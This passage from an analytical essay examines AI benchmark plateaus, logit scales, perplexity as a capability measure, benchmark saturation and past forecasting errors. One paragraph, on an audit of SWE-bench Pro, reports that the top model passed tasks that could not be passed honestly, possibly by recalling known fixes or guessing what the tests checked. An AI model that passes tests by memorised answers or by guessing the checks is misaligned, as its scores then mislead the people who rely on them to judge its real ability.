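This version predicts exactly the same score for every model on every test, so no benchmark result could favour one version over the other. If C rises in a straight line, B grows exponentially. The charts from METR and Epoch AI are related in this way, since METR's time horizon is roughly an exponential function of Epoch AI's index. People who say AI is improving steadily and people who say it is improving exponentially may therefore be describing the same results.

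A straight line on the index means only that the log-odds of passing benchmark questions grow steadily. At 14 points a year, a model's odds of answering correctly multiply by about 19 each year on a test as steep as ARC-AGI and by about 3 on one as shallow as WeirdML. The essay argues that the relation between this growth and better science or more useful work could take almost any rising form.

Some conclusions don't depend on the units. A model with a higher C than another also has a higher B, and if the record C stops rising, so does the record B. A complete stop in progress would therefore show up on any such scale that still had unsaturated tests. A slowdown might not, because the same series can be curved on one scale and straight on another.

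The essay also questions whether progress sped up in 2024. Ho and colleagues had found that ability rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* later put the acceleration at 90% and reported a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons. But from 2024, benchmark writers also produced many new tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the skills developers were training their new models for. According to the essay, these tests have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older tests, which may have weighted the scale towards reasoning and made reasoning models appear to pull ahead.

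The essay admits that this is unproved. WeirdML, a single test and so unaffected by changes in the mix of tests, showed no acceleration, which supports the idea. However, reasoning models brought large gains on ARC-AGI-1, whose puzzles date from 2019, which counts against it. Ho and colleagues also tried their method of detecting speed-ups on artificial data with no speed-up, and it falsely detected one 38% of the time.

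### Perplexity and irreducible error

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a yardstick with no exam questions in it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that AI developers should compare models, and set shared safety standards, by how well the models predict text. Developers test a model after pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token, on text it has not seen. If the model gave the actual next tokens the probabilities q₁, q₂, … , qₙ, then

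loss = −(ln q₁ + ln q₂ + … + ln qₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI tests on internal code that it kept out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.7) for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1) by the time models began solving open mathematical problems.

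Loss cannot fall to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. Suppose that after a certain phrase, writers use one word 80% of the time and another 20% of the time. A model that gives the two words equal chances has an average loss of 0.693 there. A model that gives them 70% and 30% has a loss of 0.526, and one that gives them the true 80% and 20% has a loss of 0.500. An overconfident model that gives them 95% and 5% has a loss of 0.640. No model can average below 0.500 there, because the preceding text does not determine which word the writer will choose.

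That minimum is the entropy of the text, also called its irreducible error. Every model's loss is the sum of two parts:

loss = entropy of the text + divergence of the model from the text

The divergence is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. Unlike the fitted limits for marathon times, this floor certainly exists, but its value is much harder to find. The best-known estimate comes from the Chinchilla scaling law of 2022, which extrapolated the loss to an infinitely large model with infinite data. It put the floor at 1.69 per token for one mixture of text. That figure may be too high, because it would include anything that models of that design could never learn. It also applies only to that mixture. OpenAI's losses on code are already far below 1.69, because code is easier to predict.

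*Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* uses the divergence to calculate how much text a judge who weighs evidence perfectly would need to tell whether a person or a model wrote it. Each token of human writing adds, on average, the divergence to the evidence for a human author, and the judge can decide with reasonable confidence once the total reaches ln 10, or about 2.3. That takes about 23 tokens at a divergence of 0.1, 230 at 0.01, and 2,300 at 0.001. Writing from a model near the floor is therefore hard to tell from human writing.

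### Low loss and useful ability

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Over roughly the same period, the leading models went from 5.4-minute tasks to ones of several hours on METR's scale. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress came after pretraining, mainly from reinforcement learning.

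In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, on 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer called loss an excellent research tool but warned that it takes no account of reinforcement learning (Kaplan, 2026). oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists some of Kaplan's figures, with Anthropic's own capability index in the last column.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
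|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same text-prediction loss, but their index scores are 130, 133 and 140.

Ivanov used 19 reasoning models with public weights to measure how much progress in capabilities does not show up in loss. Among models with equal perplexity, ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3-point yearly gain of the best open-weight models. The result was similar whether perplexity was measured on code or web pages. It may not hold for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov could not test.

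Improvements in pretraining itself can also barely change the loss, because loss is averaged over every token. Suppose that one token in a thousand decides whether a solution works, and that a model's probability of choosing it correctly rises from 1% to 50%. The average loss falls by only 0.004. A model can also have a lower loss than another and be wrong more often. Suppose that model A always ranks the right one of two options first but gives it a probability of only 55%, while model B gives its first choice 90% and is right nine times in ten. Model A's loss is 0.60 and model B's is 0.33. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) finds, through a mathematical analysis, that perplexity does not always favour the more accurate model.

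Anyone who took the flat stretch of OpenAI's loss curve for its floor was wrong. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the earlier rate, the loss would have taken more than six years to fall from o3's 0.902 to 0.76. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the acceleration is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI has said that its test text is small. Developers have also trained recent models more heavily on code, although Ivanov's comparison suggests that this matters little.

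Comparing companies is even harder. Each measures loss on its own code and divides text into tokens differently, so their figures are not on a common scale. A company could also change its models' loss without changing what they can do. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but might still be brilliant.

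Even a trustworthy measurement close to the floor would not show the limit of useful ability. A model that matches the probabilities of human writing reproduces its typical mistakes along with its insights, and developers can train a model beyond that by rewarding correct answers. The floor also ignores how much computing a prediction takes. If a text states two 40-digit numbers and then their product, the product adds nothing to the entropy, because unlimited computing would give every digit. A model that cannot do the multiplication still incurs loss on each of those digits. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, criticise Shannon's information theory, which defines entropy, for assuming unlimited computing and failing to pick out the useful content of data. Phone numbers and typing errors raise the floor although they are of little use, while the last hundredth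 of loss above it may come from the steps of a proof.

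## Comparing the cases: how to tell the two ceilings apart

Text-prediction loss certainly has a floor, but OpenAI's loss stayed nearly flat for years and then fell. A forecaster can know that a limit exists without knowing whether the curve has reached it. All eight cases involved this uncertainty.

| Case | Scale and its maximum | How flat the curve was | Forecast | Cause found | Evidence that settled it |
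|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | Seconds, no top mark | Women's 1500 m record stuck from 1993, the mile from 1999 | Women's 1500 m perhaps at its limit (2005) | One extreme record in the 1500 m; a real limit still possible in the mile | Faster 1500 m times from 2015 |
| Swimming | Seconds, no top mark | Men's 100 m record down only 3.2% in 31 years | World records unlikely at the 2008 Olympics | No ceiling; new suits, then faster swimmers | Slower times after the 2010 ban, then a faster record in textile |
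| Speedruns | Seconds, with a floor above zero | Gains of tenths of a second in *Super Mario Bros.* | Floor at 64% of the first time, from ten records per category | Capability ceiling in *Super Mario Bros.*, no visible floor in most categories | A tool-assisted run; forty more records per category |
| MMLU, GPQA, FrontierMath | Percent; about 94–95% on MMLU, 57% on the original FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | Top scores near 94% and 52% | Ceilings of 94% for MMLU and 70% for FrontierMath | Measurement ceiling from faulty answer keys, unproved for GPQA | Expert audits |
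| SWE-bench Verified | Percent; about 84% by audit | Gains down from 3.5 points a month to one | Slower progress, on trend | Measurement ceiling from strict tests, blurred by memorised fixes | Audit of 138 tasks; a 27-point gain on a harder test |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Percent; nearly 100% for people | 20% to 33% in four years | 85% in about 2038, on trend | Capability ceiling for models that answer directly | Reasoning models' scores on the same kind of puzzle |
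| METR time horizons | Hours; no top mark, but few long tasks | Not flat | S-curve levelling off at three to four hours | No plateau | Horizons of up to 27 hours |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Points; no top mark, but needs unsaturated tests | Not flat | Straight line from models before September 2024 | No ceiling so far | Record of 174, ahead of the trend |

In every case, the decisive evidence came from later results, a rule change, a game played by software or an audit, not from closer study of the old curve. Only two rows contain a well-supported capability ceiling. The ceiling in *Super Mario Bros.* is close to permanent because the game's code will not change. The ceiling on ARC-AGI-1 applied only to models that answered without reasoning or adapting to each puzzle.

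Most of the failed forecasts put the limit too close. The exceptions extrapolated a one-time gain. Whipp and Ward, for example, extended the rapid improvement that came when many women took up the marathon, and predicted that women would overtake men.

The cases also differ in how many results came close to the best one. Nevill and Whyte's suggested limit for the women's 1500 metres, 3:50.46, lasted ten years. *What are the human limits to the 1500 and Mile?* (Zehner, 2015) reports that Genzebe Dibaba of Ethiopia broke it in July 2015 with 3:50.07, only the second time under 3:55 since 1997. For most of those 18 years, the best women were at least four and a half seconds behind the record. If they had been near a limit, many of their times would have been just short of it, much as ten AI releases all scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. A record that stands for years with nobody near it more likely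 reflects one exceptional performance than a limit.

### Where sport misleads about AI

When a percentage score plateaus, the test should be the first place to look for the cause. Four of the five AI cases involved faulty questions, strict grading or too few hard tasks. People who learn about plateaus from athletics will look for the cause in the athletes, since a stopwatch has no ceiling.

Human bodies also change slowly. The men's marathon record improved by 4% between 2007 and 2026, which was enough to break several predicted limits. On FrontierMath Tier 4, the best score rose from about 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months. Developers can retrain a model, redesign it or give it a hundred times the computing power within a year. A plateau of two or three years therefore means little in running but is long in AI, though a plateau in AI can also end much more abruptly.

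Sports officials keep the rules fairly steady and can reverse a change they dislike. *Is the athlete or the equipment?* reports that at the 2009 world swimming championships in Rome, men broke the world record in 15 of the 20 events and women in 17. All of those men's records and 14 of the women's still stood when the paper appeared in 2011. Records stalled after Rome because high-tech swimsuits were banned. AI tests, by contrast, change along with the models. Epoch AI corrected 135 FrontierMath problems in 2026, and scores jumped for models that had not changed.

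### The saturation of 60 benchmarks

A crowded top can be measured. Akhtar and colleagues reviewed 61 reports from AI developers, which mentioned 190 benchmarks, and added widely cited tests from research papers. After filtering, they had 60 text-only benchmarks with usable leaderboards. They compared the best score on each, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅. If a test has n questions, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is roughly

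SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / n^α )

and the saturation index is

S = exp( −((s₁ − s₅) / SE)² )

An index near 1 means that the gap between first and fifth place is tiny compared with the sampling error. The exponent α sets how much weight the number of questions gets. At α = 1 every question counts in full, as in the textbook formula. Akhtar and colleagues use α = 0.5 so that a few enormous tests don't dominate. With that setting, 1,000 questions count as about 32.

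Suppose the top score is 94% and the fifth is 92% on a test of 1,000 questions. At the default setting, the standard error is 6.4 points, the two-point gap is 0.31 standard errors, and the index is exp(−0.097), or 0.91. If all the questions count in full, the standard error is 1.1 points, the gap is 1.75 standard errors, and the index is 0.05.

| Top and fifth scores | Questions | Index, default | Index, all questions in full |
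|---|---|---|---|
| 94% and 92% | 100 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| 94% and 92% | 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| 94% and 92% | 10,000 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| 30% and 28% | 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.38 |

The last row has a higher index than the second, although models that score 30% still fail most of the test. Sampling error is larger near the middle of the scale than near the ends, so the same two-point gap at 30% is weaker evidence of a real difference between models. The index also uses the best score so far in place of the test's ceiling, which puts the top model at the ceiling by definition. The index alone is therefore not enough to tell saturation from stagnation. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this and say that tight clustering at a low score doesn't mean models have solved the task.

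The index was 0.7 or more on 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and 0.9 or more on 14. Those counts depend on the settings. Changing α from 0.5 to 1 left the ranking of the benchmarks much the same (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five bands. "About half of benchmarks are saturated" is therefore a fair description at the default setting, but less reliable at other settings.

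Age and test size were the most consistent predictors. Among benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. That trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age remained a predictor in a regression that included the other properties. Test size has an effect partly because the formula includes the number of questions. In the table, lengthening the test changes the value for the same pair of scores from 0.97 to 0.74. Longer tests do separate models of similar ability better, so the advice to write more questions is still sound.

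Neither private test questions nor written answers in place of multiple choice gave measurable protection against saturation. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of the four were saturated, the true saturation rate for private tests could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%, so the result is too imprecise to rule out a large benefit. Keeping questions private helps prevent contamination, but it doesn't make them harder once models can answer them.

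Tests written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, and Akhtar and colleagues named ARC-AGI as one that had lasted. Its first version has since saturated. Akhtar and colleagues also point out that saturation can be good news, because a valid test on which every leading model does well may measure a task that AI has mastered.

### Six checks on a flat curve

A forecaster who sees a plateau can run the following checks in order. The early ones take little effort and can make the later ones unnecessary.

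1. Ask whether the scale has a maximum. In running it has none, so a measurement ceiling is out of the question from the start. Percentages have one by definition. Some scales have a hidden maximum, as METR's hours and the efficiency score of ARC-AGI-3 do.

2. Estimate the maximum without using the curve. The tool-assisted run does this for *Super Mario Bros.*, and the expert audit did it for MMLU. Most tests come with no such estimate. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes a norm of "no leaderboard without an audit trail", under which publishers would show audit results, checks for leaked answers, any hidden requirements and a second score on a cleaner subset of the test. That second score would be especially useful to forecasters. If a model scores 81% on the full test and 97% on the clean subset, most of the missing points belong to the test.

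An audited maximum is only an estimate. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, the harder test that OpenAI had recommended in February 2026. A review led by AI agents judged 200 of them broken (27.4%) and a team of engineers judged 249 (34.1%), and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. If all the broken tasks were impossible to pass honestly, the highest honest score would be between 66% and 73%, yet the best model had scored 80.3%. Some of the broken tasks had tests that were too lenient, and counting those as passable raises the maximum to between 75% and 77%. The best model must still have passed at least 26 tasks that should have been impossible to pass honestly, by remembering the fix, by guessing what the tests required or because the reviewers were too strict. A score above the audited maximum is a reason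 to look for contamination as well as to doubt the audit.

3. Give the same models a harder test. Six models were within 7.6 points of each other on FrontierCode 1.1, and the same six were 21.6 points apart on version 2.0, according to figures from Cognition. The gap also tripled in logits, from 0.3 to 1.0, so it doesn't come from the percentage scale. The comparison should include older record-holders as well as current ones, because a gap between today's models shows that they differ, while a gap between last year's best and this year's best shows progress during the plateau.

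The harder test has to measure the same skill. Krakauer found almost no correlation (0.04) between scores on HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, so a forecaster would learn very little by using one to explain a plateau on the other. Faults in the harder test matter less than they seem to, provided that every model faces the same ones. The broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro lowered the scores of old and new models alike, so they can't have produced the 27-point rise in scores, although better memory of public code could have contributed.

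4. Check whether effort and computing are still growing. Suppose that ability is constant and records come from chance alone, as in the simplest model of speedruns. After ten years of steady attempts, three further years without a record have a 77% chance and need no explanation. If the total number of attempts doubles every year instead, the chance of three years without a record is only one in eight. Something is then probably holding the scores down, either in the performers or in the test.

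Scores can also be too low because the testers limit how much a model can write. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded the software it uses to run models on SWE-bench Verified and raised this limit. The scores of the models it retested improved significantly, so some of their apparent limit had come from the old cap on writing. Epoch's default chart now shows only results from the new version, which avoids a false jump in scores.

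5. Ask what new technique could restart progress. Small experiments often show one before the records do. Greenblatt's search reached 43% on ARC-AGI-1 in mid-2024, when the official record was 33%, and Speedo's new suit was on sale a month before the plateau in men's swimming ended. Past breaks in the trend give a rough idea of how often this happens. Olympic events went through a new period about every 26 years on average. If breaks came at random at that rate, an event would have a 54% chance of at least one within twenty years, the span of the 2008 forecast for Olympic records. In speedruns, Erdil and Sevilla saw a clear break in only a few of their 25 categories and never two in the same one. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI, where the arrival of reasoning models is the best-documented break.

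A forecaster should state in advance which technique a forecast covers. In 2010, after swimmers had broken dozens of records, *Technology & swimming* still described the suits as taking athletes past physiological limits that they had nearly reached. The men's 100-metre freestyle record is now faster than any time swum in those suits. A forecast of "no more than 1% faster in textile suits by 2025" would have been easy to check.

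6. Forecast on an unbounded scale, and treat a score near the top as "at least this". GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems on the corrected FrontierMath Tier 4. If each problem were an independent trial, a 90% interval for its true success rate would run from 89% to 99.9%. In logits that is from 2.1 to 6.7, a range as wide as the whole distance from 50% to 99%. On a test as steep as ARC-AGI, it would cover about 22 points of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or more than a year and a half of progress at the recent rate. A curve fitted through 97.6% as if it were an exact measurement would bend for no good reason. Statisticians call such observations censored and give the curve credit for any value above the bound, in the same way that the record model in the speedrunning case learns from attempts that failed to beat the record.

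### Updating on a harder test

Few of these checks are conclusive, but a forecaster can use Bayes' rule to work out how much each result should change her estimate. Suppose the best scores on a test have stalled, and she thinks a measurement ceiling and a capability ceiling are equally likely explanations. She then runs the top models on a harder test of the same skill.

The probabilities in this example are invented. Under a measurement ceiling, the harder test separates the models with probability 0.9. It could fail to do so if its own questions are faulty. Under a capability ceiling, it separates them with probability 0.2, because of chance or because it happens to reward some other skill. If the models do separate, the probability of a measurement ceiling becomes

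(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 82%

If they don't, it falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.40), or about 11%. The result also depends on where she started:

| Probability of a measurement ceiling beforehand | After the models separate | After they don't |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 53% | 3% |
| 50% | 82% | 11% |
| 80% | 95% | 33% |

The first two checks help to set the starting probability that a ceiling is a measurement ceiling. For a race against the clock, that probability is zero, and no later result can change it. For a percentage test with an unaudited answer key and scores in the nineties, 80% may be reasonable.

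A second harder test that also separates the models would take her from 82% to 95%, but only if the two tests' errors are independent. Two programming tests built from public code don't meet that condition, because a model may remember the answers to both. A test on which almost every model scores zero gives her no evidence about the plateau, so she should not count it as a failure to separate the models. On FrontierMath Erdős, for example, four of the five models scored 0%.

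The calculation also assumes that only one explanation is true, but a plateau can have both causes. On SWE-bench Verified, strict tests hid some progress while the models still failed some sound tasks. In that case, an audit that estimates how many of the missing points come from each cause is more useful than a probability that one explanation is true.

### What the wrong diagnosis has cost

In the opening example, misreading the plateau caused a 52-point error. Real forecasters have made larger errors. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and events they expected within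 six months tended to take between six and 18.

Todd's own forecasts were among those that missed. In August 2025 Todd estimated that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, 62 points above the 2026 estimate. Part of the gap came from the test, since no model could legitimately have scored 97% until Epoch AI repaired the faulty problems. But the 32% forecast was too low even for the faulty version, on which models passed that score within months.

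Todd gives two reasons for the error: in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, and Todd often forecast a value halfway between that trend and the older, slower one. Such an average can be far from both possible outcomes. In the opening example, the harder test gives 95% in one world and 43% in the other, so a forecaster who predicts 69% is off by 26 points in either world. She would do better to state both outcomes and the odds she gives each.

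The other reason was the scale. Todd had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is comparable to a rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. In logits, these three steps are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.2. Counting doublings works only for low scores, because a score of 60% can't double. A rise from 96% to 98% is also 0.7 logits, so steady progress can look slow at both ends of a percentage chart.

Forecasts over a single year have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looked at a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median was 12.6 points too low on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, and 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Like Todd's, these were underestimates, but much smaller ones, perhaps because a wrong growth rate has less effect over one year.

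The largest error concerned open problems in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another prize problem, followed in November. Todd had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making new discoveries, and partly for that reason gave AI a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027. Expecting that gap amounted to predicting a capability ceiling just above the level of FrontierMath, and no test result had supported that prediction.

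Todd's evidence doesn't show that people always underestimate AI. The forecasts cover the same 18 months of unusually fast progress, so the misses largely share one cause and are weaker evidence than their number suggests. But benchmarks alone don't explain the misses, because forecasters underestimated revenue too. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for all the leading AI companies may turn out too high. Most forecasters also correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.
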